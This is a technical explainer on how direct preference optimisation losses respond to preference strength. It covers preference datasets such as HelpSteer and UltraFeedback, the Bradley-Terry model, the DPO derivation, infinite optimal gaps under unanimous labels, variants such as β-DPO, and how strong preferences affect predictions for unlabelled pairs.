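# How direct preference optimisation losses respond to the strength of preference pairs

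## What the strength of a preference is, and how DPO learns from pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better one. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a replacement for a longer procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Later variants include IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO and BPO.

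A response may win narrowly, because its layout is slightly tidier, or clearly, because its rival gets the facts wrong. The usual training data record both as the same kind of win. Each loss function (the formula whose value training is meant to reduce) therefore rests on a different assumption about how strong a preference a win indicates.

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. Developers then teach it to follow instructions and tune it to people's preferences. Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference tuning works on whole responses rather than single words, and it shows a model what to avoid as well as what to produce.

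### Where preference pairs come from

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The simplest way to get one is to ask a person which of two responses they prefer. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used, contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a label for the one a human preferred. This is a hard label, meaning it records which response was preferred but not how strongly or by how many people.

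Other datasets also record how much better one response is than the other. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators rate each pair on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with "better" and "slightly better" in between. Annotators could reject both responses as invalid, but the scale had no zero for a tie because the researchers wanted them to look harder at small differences. For each pair, the team kept the three labels closest to one another, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. It removed the 10% of pairs whose three labels spread over more than two points and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

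The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), uses the same scale and much the same cleaning. Its 40,476 comparisons came from more than 6,400 annotators and cover general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. The release includes pairs whose ratings average to a tie, but the team left them out when training reward models.

Language models can also judge responses. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 scored four responses to each of 64,000 prompts out of ten for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. These scores rate single responses, so they have to be converted into pairs. In a common conversion, which the HelpSteer2 paper describes, the response with the highest average score becomes the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the rejected one. A pair with scores of 9 and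 8.5 therefore gets the same labels as a pair with scores of 9 and 3.

| Dataset | Judges | Record of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | Humans | None; hard labels only |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 3–5 humans per pair | Grades from "slightly better" to "much better" |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3–5 humans per pair | The same grades, plus averaged ties |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Marks for each response, which the usual conversion into pairs discards |

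How researchers pair scored samples also affects which preference strengths end up in the data. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues had a small model write four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and formed all six possible pairs from each set of four, so the data included both near-ties and lopsided pairs. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, sampled eight answers to each mathematics problem, ranked them by whether the final result was correct, and paired the highest-ranked answer with the lowest. They skipped any problem on which all eight answers earned the same reward. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, every remaining pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer, and the reward gap is the same for all pairs.

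### Four quantities that share one name

Papers on preference training use "strength" for at least four different things.

- The agreement probability, p, is the share of annotators who would prefer the chosen response. A toss-up has p = 0.5 and a unanimous preference has p = 1.
- The external reward gap is the difference between the scores that a separate reward model or rater gives the two responses.
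- The strength label is a recorded grade such as "slightly better".
- The log-ratio gap, h, belongs to the model in training. It measures how much more that model has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, starting from a frozen reference copy.

A rule in NVIDIA's instructions for HelpSteer2 shows how the four measures can differ for the same pair. When two answers tie in every other respect, annotators should prefer the shorter and mark it "slightly better". If two explanations of photosynthesis are correct and equally clear, but one is 80 words and the other 100, every annotator who follows the rule picks the shorter, so p is 1, the maximum. The strength label is also 1, but that is the weakest grade on its scale. A reward model that tends to favour detail might score the longer answer 0.2 points higher, which would make the external reward gap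 negative. Before training starts, h is zero because the model still matches its reference copy.

Conversely, p can be 0.5 even when every annotator has a strong preference. On a divisive political question, for example, half the annotators may strongly prefer one essay and half the other.

HelpSteer2's annotators labelled how strongly they preferred one response in each pair, and also rated each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. The averaged strength labels have a correlation of 0.90 with the differences between those ratings. In 93.4% of pairs with a strong preference, the ratings differ by three or four points. The two measures agree less well when the ratings are equal, since annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of those pairs.

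Strength labels also depend on who gives them. In HelpSteer2, annotators' graded labels agreed only moderately before cleaning, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In HelpSteer3, most labels for general, science and programming prompts fall near "better" in one direction or the other, while those for multilingual prompts cluster around a tie. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two companies trained annotators to judge more or less boldly, but add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Either way, "better" may not mean the same strength of preference throughout the dataset.

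Agreement also depends on who the judges are. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that in the MultiPref dataset, the majority of experts and the majority of crowd workers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of comparisons. A broader count of diverging majorities stayed near 50% whether the models that produced the responses were close in quality or far apart. So p depends on the pool of annotators as well as the pair, and a different pool can reverse the majority preference.

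The model's own reward gap also differs from the external one. *Less is More* (2025) plotted external reward gaps against those implied by a model already trained with DPO, and the two diverged on the same pairs.

The HelpSteer cleaning rules also remove every pair on which the labels that the team kept disagree about the winner. Individual labels skip zero, so two annotators who disagree about the winner must be at least two points apart. Because the rules allow a spread of no more than two, the only possible clash is between −1 and 1. Three labels that mix those values average to a third in one direction or the other, which rounds to zero, and the pair is dropped. The kept labels for each remaining pair therefore agree on the winner, while the strength labels across pairs range over all three grades.

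That affects the best direct test of whether strength labels predict agreement. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) took HelpSteer3 pairs on which all but one held-out annotator agreed about the winner, and measured how often the held-out annotator agreed too. The rate was 96.35% when the other annotators' labels were weak and 100% when they were moderate or strong. But the dataset's cleaning guarantees the 100%. When two labels average more than 1.5, a dissenting third would make the spread exceed two points, and the pair would be removed. A link between strength and agreement is plausible, but this test cannot show how close it is in raw judgments.

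### The Bradley-Terry model

DPO needs some rule that connects preferences to numbers, and it takes one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y). The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

p = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward difference of 0 gives p = 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Inverting the function gives reward difference = log( p / (1 − p) ). The difference is 2.2 if nine people in ten prefer the same response and 4.6 if 99 in a hundred do, but no finite difference corresponds to everyone preferring it.

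This model ties the level of agreement directly to the reward difference, so it cannot represent a small difference that everyone notices, like the 20 spare words in the photosynthesis example. Khorasani and colleagues divide the reward difference by a noise level that varies with the prompt, so a small difference can produce near-unanimity when the noise is low. However, only the ratio can be estimated from choices alone. Doubling both the difference and the noise leaves every probability unchanged, so a large difference on a noisy prompt can produce the same data as a small difference on a prompt with little noise. Standard Bradley-Terry uses the same noise level for every prompt, and DPO inherits that assumption.

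The model also assumes that one set of rewards fits everyone. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that people's preferences can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and that annotators have different preferences. A single set of rewards can't exactly reproduce either the cycles or the differences between annotators.

Only differences between rewards matter, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability.

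### From a reward to the DPO loss

RLHF uses Bradley-Terry in its first step. Developers fit a reward model, a separate network, so that its scores make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. They then train the language model, called the policy and written π, to earn high reward without drifting far from the reference policy π_ref, the frozen copy from which it started. In symbols, they look for the π that maximises

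E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where E is an average over responses that the policy itself generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they part. The constant β sets the price of drifting.

DPO reaches the solution of this problem without building the reward model. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues goes through four steps.

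First comes the best possible policy. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log( π / π_ref ) − r/β. Since r/β equals log exp(r/β), the two terms merge into log( π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)) ). The denominator looks almost like a policy, except that its values do not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by their sum, Z(x), repairs that and gives

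π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

The remaining quantity to minimise is KL( π ‖ π* ) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimum is therefore π*, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. If a prompt had only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy and one reward point apart, the better one would have a probability of 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5 and 99.995% at β = 0.1.

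The second step reads the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward, a score obtained by comparing the policy with its reference. The second is infeasible to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write.

In the third step the nuisance disappears. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one (w for winner, l for loser), the subtraction leaves

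p = σ( β · h ), where h = log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ).

This h is the log-ratio gap. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, a log-ratio of this kind can represent any reward function up to a per-prompt constant, which affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

Finally, the policy in training takes the place of π* in h, and training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The loss is

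L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β · h ) ],

with the average now running over the pairs in the dataset. Training needs only the probabilities that two models assign to two given texts. It involves no separate reward model and generates no new text along the way. In the original experiments on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for RLHF with the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO.

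The derivation also links two of the senses of strength, since β · h equals the reward difference at the exact optimum. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) uses this identity to measure how far a model is from that optimum on a given pair. It subtracts the size of the model's implicit reward gap from the size of the external reward gap.

### Only the direction goes in

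L_DPO uses only the texts in the data and which response is labelled y_w. As Khorasani and colleagues put it, the objective uses the direction of a preference but not its strength. The loss has no term for p, an external reward gap or a strength label.

The training updates make this concrete. For each pair, DPO moves the model's parameters along

β · σ( −β · h ) · [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ].

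The bracket is the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it scales the update, and is large while the model still ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as h grows. At the start of training h is zero for every pair, so the σ term is always one half. A pair where the chosen response is better only in its punctuation therefore gets the same weight as a pair where only the chosen response is true. The weights diverge later, but they depend on the model's progress on each pair and not on how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response.

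Strength can still enter by one route, which is repetition. Suppose the dataset contains the same pair four times, and three labels favour one response while the fourth favours the other. The average loss on that pair is

−0.75 · log σ( β · h ) − 0.25 · log σ( −β · h ),

and it reaches its minimum where σ( β · h ) = 0.75. The conflicting label acts as a brake, and the model settles at the gap that Bradley-Terry assigns to 75% agreement. With β at 0.1, the default in the original paper, that means h ≈ 11: the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. This sounds extreme, but h adds up over every word of a response, and across a hundred words it comes to about 0.11 each. Remove the dissenting label and the brake is gone, since a single label or a unanimous set gives the loss no finite gap at which to stop.

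Real datasets seldom contain such repetition. Khorasani and colleagues found that 6,764 of the 6,765 prompts in the HelpSteer2 training set have just one distinct pair of responses, as do 22,112 of 22,756 in HelpSteer3. Several annotators judged each pair, but cleaning removed the pairs on which the retained votes conflicted, and the training set has only one averaged label for each remaining pair. Because one network handles all the pairs, opposing labels on similar pairs can still limit each other's effect, to the extent that the model treats those pairs as similar. Careful cleaning makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the disagreement from which DPO could have inferred that a preference was weak.

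### Five other losses

Five later losses change parts of DPO. IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one that pulls every pair towards the same finite gap, to counter DPO's tendency to overfit when preferences are unanimous. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses, and uses single responses marked good or bad rather than pairs. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference policy, scores each response by its average log-probability per token, and aims for the chosen response to outscore the rejected one by a target margin. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) also drops the reference policy and adds a comparison of the two responses' odds to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response, which combines fine-tuning and preference learning in one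 training stage. BPO (balanced preference optimisation) measures separately how far the chosen response's probability has risen and how far the rejected one's has fallen, and focuses training on whichever has moved less.

The first four descriptions follow the survey by Raheja and Pochhi. Several methods go by the name BPO. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025), for instance, uses the abbreviation for a different extension of DPO. Here BPO always means the balanced method of Sun and colleagues.

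## How the DPO loss responds to weak, strong and unanimous preferences

The calculation for three labels against one works for any level of agreement. It gives the log-ratio gap at which training would settle if every pair had many labels. It also shows why training does not settle at any such gap on ordinary data, where each pair has only one label.

### The gap at which the loss is lowest

Suppose many annotators label the same pair, and a share p of them favours the chosen response. The average loss on that pair is

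L(h) = −p · log σ( βh ) − (1 − p) · log σ( −βh ).

Raising h lowers the first term and raises the second. The slope of the sum is

dL/dh = β · [ σ( βh ) − p ],

which is negative as long as σ(βh) is below p and positive once it is above. The loss therefore has a single minimum, where σ(βh) = p. Solving for h gives

h = logit(p) / β, where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, of all functions that assign a number to a prompt and two responses, the log-odds of the preference has the lowest expected loss.

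If 80% of annotators prefer the chosen response, the odds are 4 to 1 and the logit is 1.386. With β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at h = 1.386/0.1 ≈ 13.9. At that point, the policy's odds of producing the chosen response rather than the rejected one are 4¹⁰, or about a million, times the reference policy's odds.

| Agreement p | logit(p) | Best h at β = 0.1 | Best h at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
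| 0.6 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 22.0 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46.0 | 9.2 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

With enough labels, DPO treats weak preferences sensibly. A tie leaves the pair where the reference policy had it, and a narrow majority moves it a little. DPO handles near-unanimous preferences less well. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the logit grows as much from a tiny rise in agreement near certainty as from a large rise near a toss-up. Going from 50% to 60% agreement adds 0.41 to the logit, and so does going from 99% to about 99.3%. There is little obvious reason to want a model to change as much for the second rise as for the first.

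At p = 1 the minimum disappears. The slope becomes β · [ σ(βh) − 1 ], which is negative for every finite h, so a larger gap always lowers the loss. Changing β doesn't restore the minimum, because the optimal gap is infinite for any β. β scales the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, but that penalty is bounded. If a prompt has two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, and the trained policy drops one of them, the KL divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69. An infinite reward difference outweighs 0.69β for any β, so the best policy gives the rejected response a probability of zero. Azar and colleagues note that the regularisation gets weaker as preferences become more deterministic.

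The labels for a pair are often unanimous, even though truly unanimous preferences may be rare. Azar and colleagues give the example of a pair whose true agreement is 80% but which has only a few labels in the dataset, all of them the same. A single label always gives an observed agreement of 100%, and at 80% true agreement it favours the wrong response one time in five. Three independent labels would all agree 52% of the time, five would do so 33% of the time, and ten 11%. A dataset with one hard label per pair therefore gives every pair an infinite best gap, whether the true agreement is 55% or 100%.

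### Which pairs drive the updates

No policy reaches an infinite gap in a finite number of steps. The result in practice depends on how strongly each pair changes the policy during training, which depends on the factor σ(−βh) in DPO's update.

Every pair starts with a factor of one half, but the updates can still differ in size because the factor multiplies the difference between the two responses' gradients. If the responses share most of their wording, those gradients largely cancel. With β at 0.1, the factor falls to 0.1, a fifth of its starting value, for a pair that has reached h = 22, and to 0.01 for a pair at h = 46. For a pair that the policy has moved in the wrong direction, to h = −22, the factor rises to 0.9, close to its upper limit of 1, which is twice the starting value.

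This factor matters: when Rafailov and colleagues took it out, so that every pair pushed with constant force, the language model could degenerate.

The same factor explains where h settles when labels for a pair disagree. At 80% agreement and h = 13.9, the factor is 0.2 for each label favouring the chosen response and 0.8 for each label against it. There are four labels in favour for every one against, so their gradients cancel (4 × 0.2 = 0.8) and h stops changing.

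For a pair with a single label, the gradient on h shrinks as h grows but never reaches zero. In a simplified case where gradient descent moves h directly in very small steps, raising the implied agreement from 50% to 99% takes about ten times as long as raising it from 50% to 90%, and reaching 99.9% takes about ten times as long again. The gap grows roughly with the logarithm of training time, which is slow enough for the number of training steps to act as a regulariser, even though the loss has no finite target.

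Pairs whose labels fit the rest of the data soon reach a large h and then contribute little to training. Pairs that the policy still fails to separate keep their weight. Some of these are difficult and worth learning and others are mislabelled, but the same weighting factor applies to both. For mislabelled pairs, the rest of the data pushes h below zero despite the upward pull of the label, so their weight rises above one half.

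Neither group corresponds neatly to weak or strong preferences. If annotators always choose the shorter of two equally good answers, the preference is slight but easy to learn, and such pairs may lose their weight early. When one response gets an obscure date wrong, annotators may overwhelmingly prefer the other, and the pair may still keep its weight until the end of training because no other pair helps the policy learn that date.

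### What skipping the reward model removes

RLHF has the same problem in theory. It fits a reward model to hard labels with the same logistic loss, so the optimal reward difference for a unanimous pair is also infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this problem in practice because developers regularise the reward models, which leaves them underfitted and keeps their scores finite.

Because the underfitted reward model gives finite scores, the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves in the second stage. Suppose the model scores the two responses in a unanimous pair 3 points apart. The best policy then has a gap of 3/β, which is 30 at β = 0.1 and 6 at β = 0.5, so a developer can make the policy more cautious by raising β. DPO merges the two stages and has no separate reward model to underfit. Azar and colleagues conclude that it therefore loses the regularisation that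 the underfitted model supplied.

*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) gives some support to the argument that the intermediate reward model helps. It trains the policy to match the scores of an explicit reward model instead of fitting the labels directly. The results were similar to those of direct methods on unbiased preference data, and significantly better than those of both DPO and IPO on biased data. However, biased data are a different problem from unanimous labels, and IPO, Azar and colleagues' own method, also did worse even though it has no infinite gap.

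Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping is standard practice and can curtail this kind of overfitting in DPO. The slow growth of h also supports the case for early stopping, but it is unclear whether developers can tell when to stop.

Later experiments are discouraging on that point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a third loss, each at seven values of β. With loose regularisation, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best win rate, as judged by GPT-4, after about a quarter of one pass through the data, and then got worse. DPO's loss and its accuracy at ranking pairs were poor guides to the decline, since neither had much relation to the win rate.

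Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tested the reply more directly in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They trained several models for multiple epochs on UltraFeedback and compared each checkpoint's answers with those of the initial model. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply for every base model. The usual rule of stopping at the lowest evaluation loss did not pick the best checkpoint. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that DPO did worse when trained on the full dataset than on 100,000 samples. The paper suggests that this was due to overfitting to the training prompts, but does not test that explanation.

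Early stopping therefore works if someone generates answers at many checkpoints and judges them. This takes more work than reading a validation loss, and part of DPO's appeal was that training required no generation.

It is less certain how much of the decline comes from infinite gaps. IPO also got worse with training in the 2024 experiments, although less so, and the largest model trained with it hardly declined. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues propose another cause, which applies even to weak preferences. The loss constrains only the gap between responses in the data, and many policies can have the same gap. Their smallest example has three possible responses and two labels, one for the first response over the second and one for the reverse. The loss is lowest when those two responses are equally likely. A policy that gives each a probability of one half satisfies this, but so does one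 that gives both a probability near zero and almost everything to the third response, which does not appear in the data.

### A target set by the reference policy

Because h measures only a change from the reference policy, it does not show which of the two responses the trained policy is more likely to write. For that, let d be the plain gap, log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), and let d_ref be the same quantity for the reference policy. Since h = d − d_ref, the best plain gap for a pair with agreement p is

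d = d_ref + logit(p) / β.

If the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough, a weak preference leaves the chosen one less likely even at the optimum. Suppose d_ref = −20 and β = 0.1. With 90% agreement, h is 22 and the plain gap ends at +2, so the chosen response becomes the more likely one. With 80% agreement, h is 13.9 and the plain gap ends at −6.1, so the rejected response is still about 460 times as likely as the chosen one.

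In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this to criticise DPO. They argue that its derivation tacitly assumes that the optimal RLHF policy gives the chosen response the higher probability in every pair. This holds only if d_ref is greater than −(r_w − r_l)/β, where r_w and r_l are the true rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. When it fails, they say, the two methods optimise different objectives, with RLHF balancing reward against drift from the reference policy and DPO only improving on that policy. They call the policies with d above d_ref but below zero the "undesirable solution space".

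A policy in that region can have a low loss. In the example with d_ref = −20, the loss on a single hard label starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.13 by the time the two responses are equally likely. More than four fifths of the possible reduction in loss therefore happens while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability.

The arithmetic is right, but the claim about equivalence goes too far. The derivation of DPO requires only that the reward difference equal β · h, which holds whether d is positive or negative, so the chosen response need not be more likely. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever the Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also leaves the rejected response more likely in these cases, and call that the optimal trade-off. The two methods do differ on hard labels, where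 RLHF with a finite reward converges but DPO keeps raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. This would eventually move the policy out of the undesirable region.

Their argument that policies get trapped also needs a correction. They state that the gradient is small when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, but by their own formula the factor that scales the gradient starts at one half whatever the reference policy prefers. It then shrinks as the policy shifts towards the chosen response. When the policy gives both responses equal probability, the factor is σ(β · d_ref), which is 0.12 for d_ref = −20 and 0.0025 for d_ref = −60. A badly misordered pair therefore moves quickly at first and very slowly near that point, and an ordinary training run may well end before the policy favours the chosen response.

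A geometric picture makes the role of the reference policy easier to see. A margin ranking loss is zero once one score exceeds another by a set target, and rises in a straight line below it. Yang and colleagues show that DPO's loss divided by β approaches

max( 0, d_ref − d )

as β grows without limit. DPO is then a softened ranking loss whose target is d_ref. Where the reference policy already prefers the chosen response, the target is positive. Where it prefers the rejected one, the target is negative, and the loss can reach zero with the pair still in the wrong order.

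Cho's blog post *Continued musing on DPO*, from around the time SimPO appeared, had reached the same reading by replacing DPO's loss with a hinge. Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference, so d equals d_ref and the hinge loss is already zero. Cho suspected that DPO, too, would learn very little. This does not hold at usual settings such as β = 0.1, where the corner of the hinge is so rounded that the loss starts at 0.69 and keeps falling long after d has passed d_ref. The limit identifies the target correctly but greatly understates how far past it DPO pushes d.

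A low DPO loss does give a weaker guarantee, about contextual preference accuracy. Wills and colleagues define this as the share of comparisons in which the preferred response's probability, relative to the other response's, is higher under the policy than under the reference policy. They prove that this accuracy falls short of its maximum by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, which is the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. If the loss is within 0.02 of its minimum, the accuracy is within 0.2 of its maximum. The result does not extend to how often the policy makes the preferred response the more probable of the two, and it does not rule out both responses becoming less likely, a problem that BPO tries to address.

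It is unclear how much a wrong plain order matters. A longer answer usually has a lower total log-probability, so a d_ref of −20 may arise because the preferred response is a few sentences longer, rather than because the reference model tends to give bad answers. Either response may also be so improbable that the policy will never generate it word for word.

Yang and colleagues propose a fix called constrained preference optimisation, which subtracts an extra margin from β · h inside the loss. The margin is larger when the reference policy gives the two responses low probabilities. If it is set large enough, the optimal policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. They trained Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to everyday instructions with those of a baseline. The length-controlled win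 rate was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder questions, it was 32.6% against 28.9%. The gains are small to moderate, and an overall win rate cannot show whether they came from pairs that the reference policy ranked in the wrong order.

### Matching β to the gap between responses

If β sets how far a given level of agreement moves the policy, the best β might depend on the pairs. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *β-DPO*, using the Helpful and Harmless dataset and Pythia, a family of small open models. They called the original pairs "low gap" because both responses came from the same model and tended to be similar. For a "high gap" version, they kept each chosen response and replaced the rejected one with text from a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They trained for one epoch on each version and had GPT-4 compare each resulting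 model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to these measurements in *ξ-DPO* and reported the win rates below. The 2024 text gives the first figure as 42 rather than 43.

| Training pairs | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low gap | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| High gap | 7% | 28% | 31% |

A β of 0.1 was the best of the three values for the original pairs but did very badly on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that close pairs carry fine-grained information and call for large updates, while a low β on lopsided pairs leads to overfitting. This agrees with the formula for h. For any level of implied agreement, the gap at β = 0.1 is five times the gap at β = 0.5, and a policy that can easily distinguish the responses will move much further from its reference at the lower β.

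But the experiment changed more than the strength of preference. Nobody labelled the high-gap pairs, so the chosen response counts as better because of its source. Since the two responses come from different sources, the policy may learn to recognise the source rather than the quality. The rejected texts resemble what a fine-tuned Pythia model writes, so lowering their probability may damage the model's ordinary output. Any of these could contribute to the 7%. The results show that the best β depends on the data, but not that it depends on agreement or an external reward gap.

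Fan and colleagues explain the measurements by treating β as a filter. They analyse SimPO's rewards, which don't use a reference policy, but the explanation also applies to DPO. The full weight on a pair is β · σ(−βh). A small increase in β raises this weight when βh is below about 1.28 and lowers it when βh is above that. At β = 0.1, the threshold is h ≈ 12.8. A higher β therefore shifts training towards pairs that the policy has in the wrong order or has barely separated, and away from those it has separated well. When the pairs are lopsided, many are well separated, and filtering these out keeps the policy from moving too far. In DPO, this filtering can only begin after some training.

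Wu and colleagues turned their finding into a rule that resets β for each batch of training pairs:

β_batch = [ 1 + α · ( M̄ − M₀ ) ] · β₀.

Here β₀ is the ordinary setting, usually 0.1, and M̄ is the batch's average implicit reward gap, the mean of β₀ · h. M₀ is a running average of M̄, updated after each batch to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the new M̄. The constant α sets how strongly β reacts, and values between 0.6 and 1 tended to work best. With α = 0.6 and β₀ = 0.1, a batch whose average gap is 1 above the running average gets a β of 0.16, and a batch that is 1 below gets 0.04.

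The rule needs no strength labels because M̄ comes from the policy being trained. M̄ is high when the policy has already separated the pairs, whatever annotators thought of them, so the rule does not measure the strength of anyone's preference.

A second component filters each batch, keeping a random 80% of the pairs but favouring those whose implicit reward gap is close to M₀. Wu and colleagues reason that the model has little left to learn from pairs with very large positive gaps, and that pairs with very negative gaps may be mislabelled. A separate test supports the second point. They ranked the pairs in each batch by gradient size and found that dropping the top 20%, the pairs DPO weights most heavily, raised win rates more than dropping the bottom 20% or 10% from each end.

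On the original dataset, the 2.8-billion-parameter model won 51.5% of comparisons with plain DPO, 55.2% with the changing β alone, 53.4% with filtering alone and 57.1% with both. On mixtures with 10% high-gap pairs, the batch rule raised DPO's win rate from 50.2% to 57.7%. With 40% high-gap pairs, plain DPO won 29.2% and the batch rule only 34.9%. Setting β separately for each pair did far worse, at 16.8%, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overly strong updates on outliers.

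They also tried replacing the policy's own gap with one from a separate reward model, in tests with SimPO's loss instead of DPO's. With the stronger of two reward models, the batch rule raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 54.9%, while the per-pair rule lowered it to 49.1%. So a better measure of strength did not make adjusting β for each pair safe, at least with this formula.

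Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, identifies a flaw in the formula. Because it is linear, β_batch turns negative when the batch average falls more than 1/α below M₀. With α = 0.6, a shortfall of 2 gives a β of −0.02. A negative β reverses the update, so DPO would raise the rejected response relative to the chosen one on the batches that are hardest for the policy. Averaging over 64 pairs makes such a shortfall less likely, and a lower limit on β would prevent negative values. The per-pair version is more prone to them because a single pair can stray much further from the average than a batch can.

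Rho also objects that a single β for a whole batch is a compromise when the batch contains both close and lopsided pairs, and that the filter discards pairs at both extremes that might still be useful. A floor on β would fix neither problem. Rho's alternative keeps every pair and weights each one by a reward model's estimate of its gap.

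## How very strong preferences disturb predictions about unseen pairs

Annotators compare only a few of the responses that a model could give, so training also determines preferences for many pairs that nobody labelled. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) found in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* that when labelled preferences are close to unanimous, a small change in one can have a very large effect on the prediction for an unlabelled pair.

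### How two comparisons determine a third

Let p(i, j) be the share of annotators who would prefer response i to response j. Suppose the data compare i with k and k with j, but never i with j. If preferences depend only on differences between hidden scores, the two known comparisons determine the missing one, because score differences add up:

s_i − s_j = (s_i − s_k) + (s_k − s_j).

In the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference is the logarithm of the odds, so adding differences means multiplying odds. If the odds are 3 to 1 for i over k and 2 to 1 for k over j, they are 6 to 1 for i over j. Written with probabilities, the rule is

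p(i, j) = p(i, k) · p(k, j) / D, where D = p(i, k) · p(k, j) + (1 − p(i, k)) · (1 − p(k, j)).

DPO's implicit rewards satisfy this rule for any policy because the log-ratio gap h is a difference between two numbers, one for each response. The gap between i and j therefore always equals the gap between i and k plus the gap between k and j.

The derivative gives the effect of a small change in p(i, k) while p(k, j) stays fixed:

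∂p(i, j) / ∂p(i, k) = p(k, j) · (1 − p(k, j)) / D².

The slope also equals p(i, j) · (1 − p(i, j)) divided by p(i, k) · (1 − p(i, k)). The divisor approaches zero as p(i, k) approaches 0 or 1, so the slope is large when the labelled preference is nearly unanimous and the predicted one is not.

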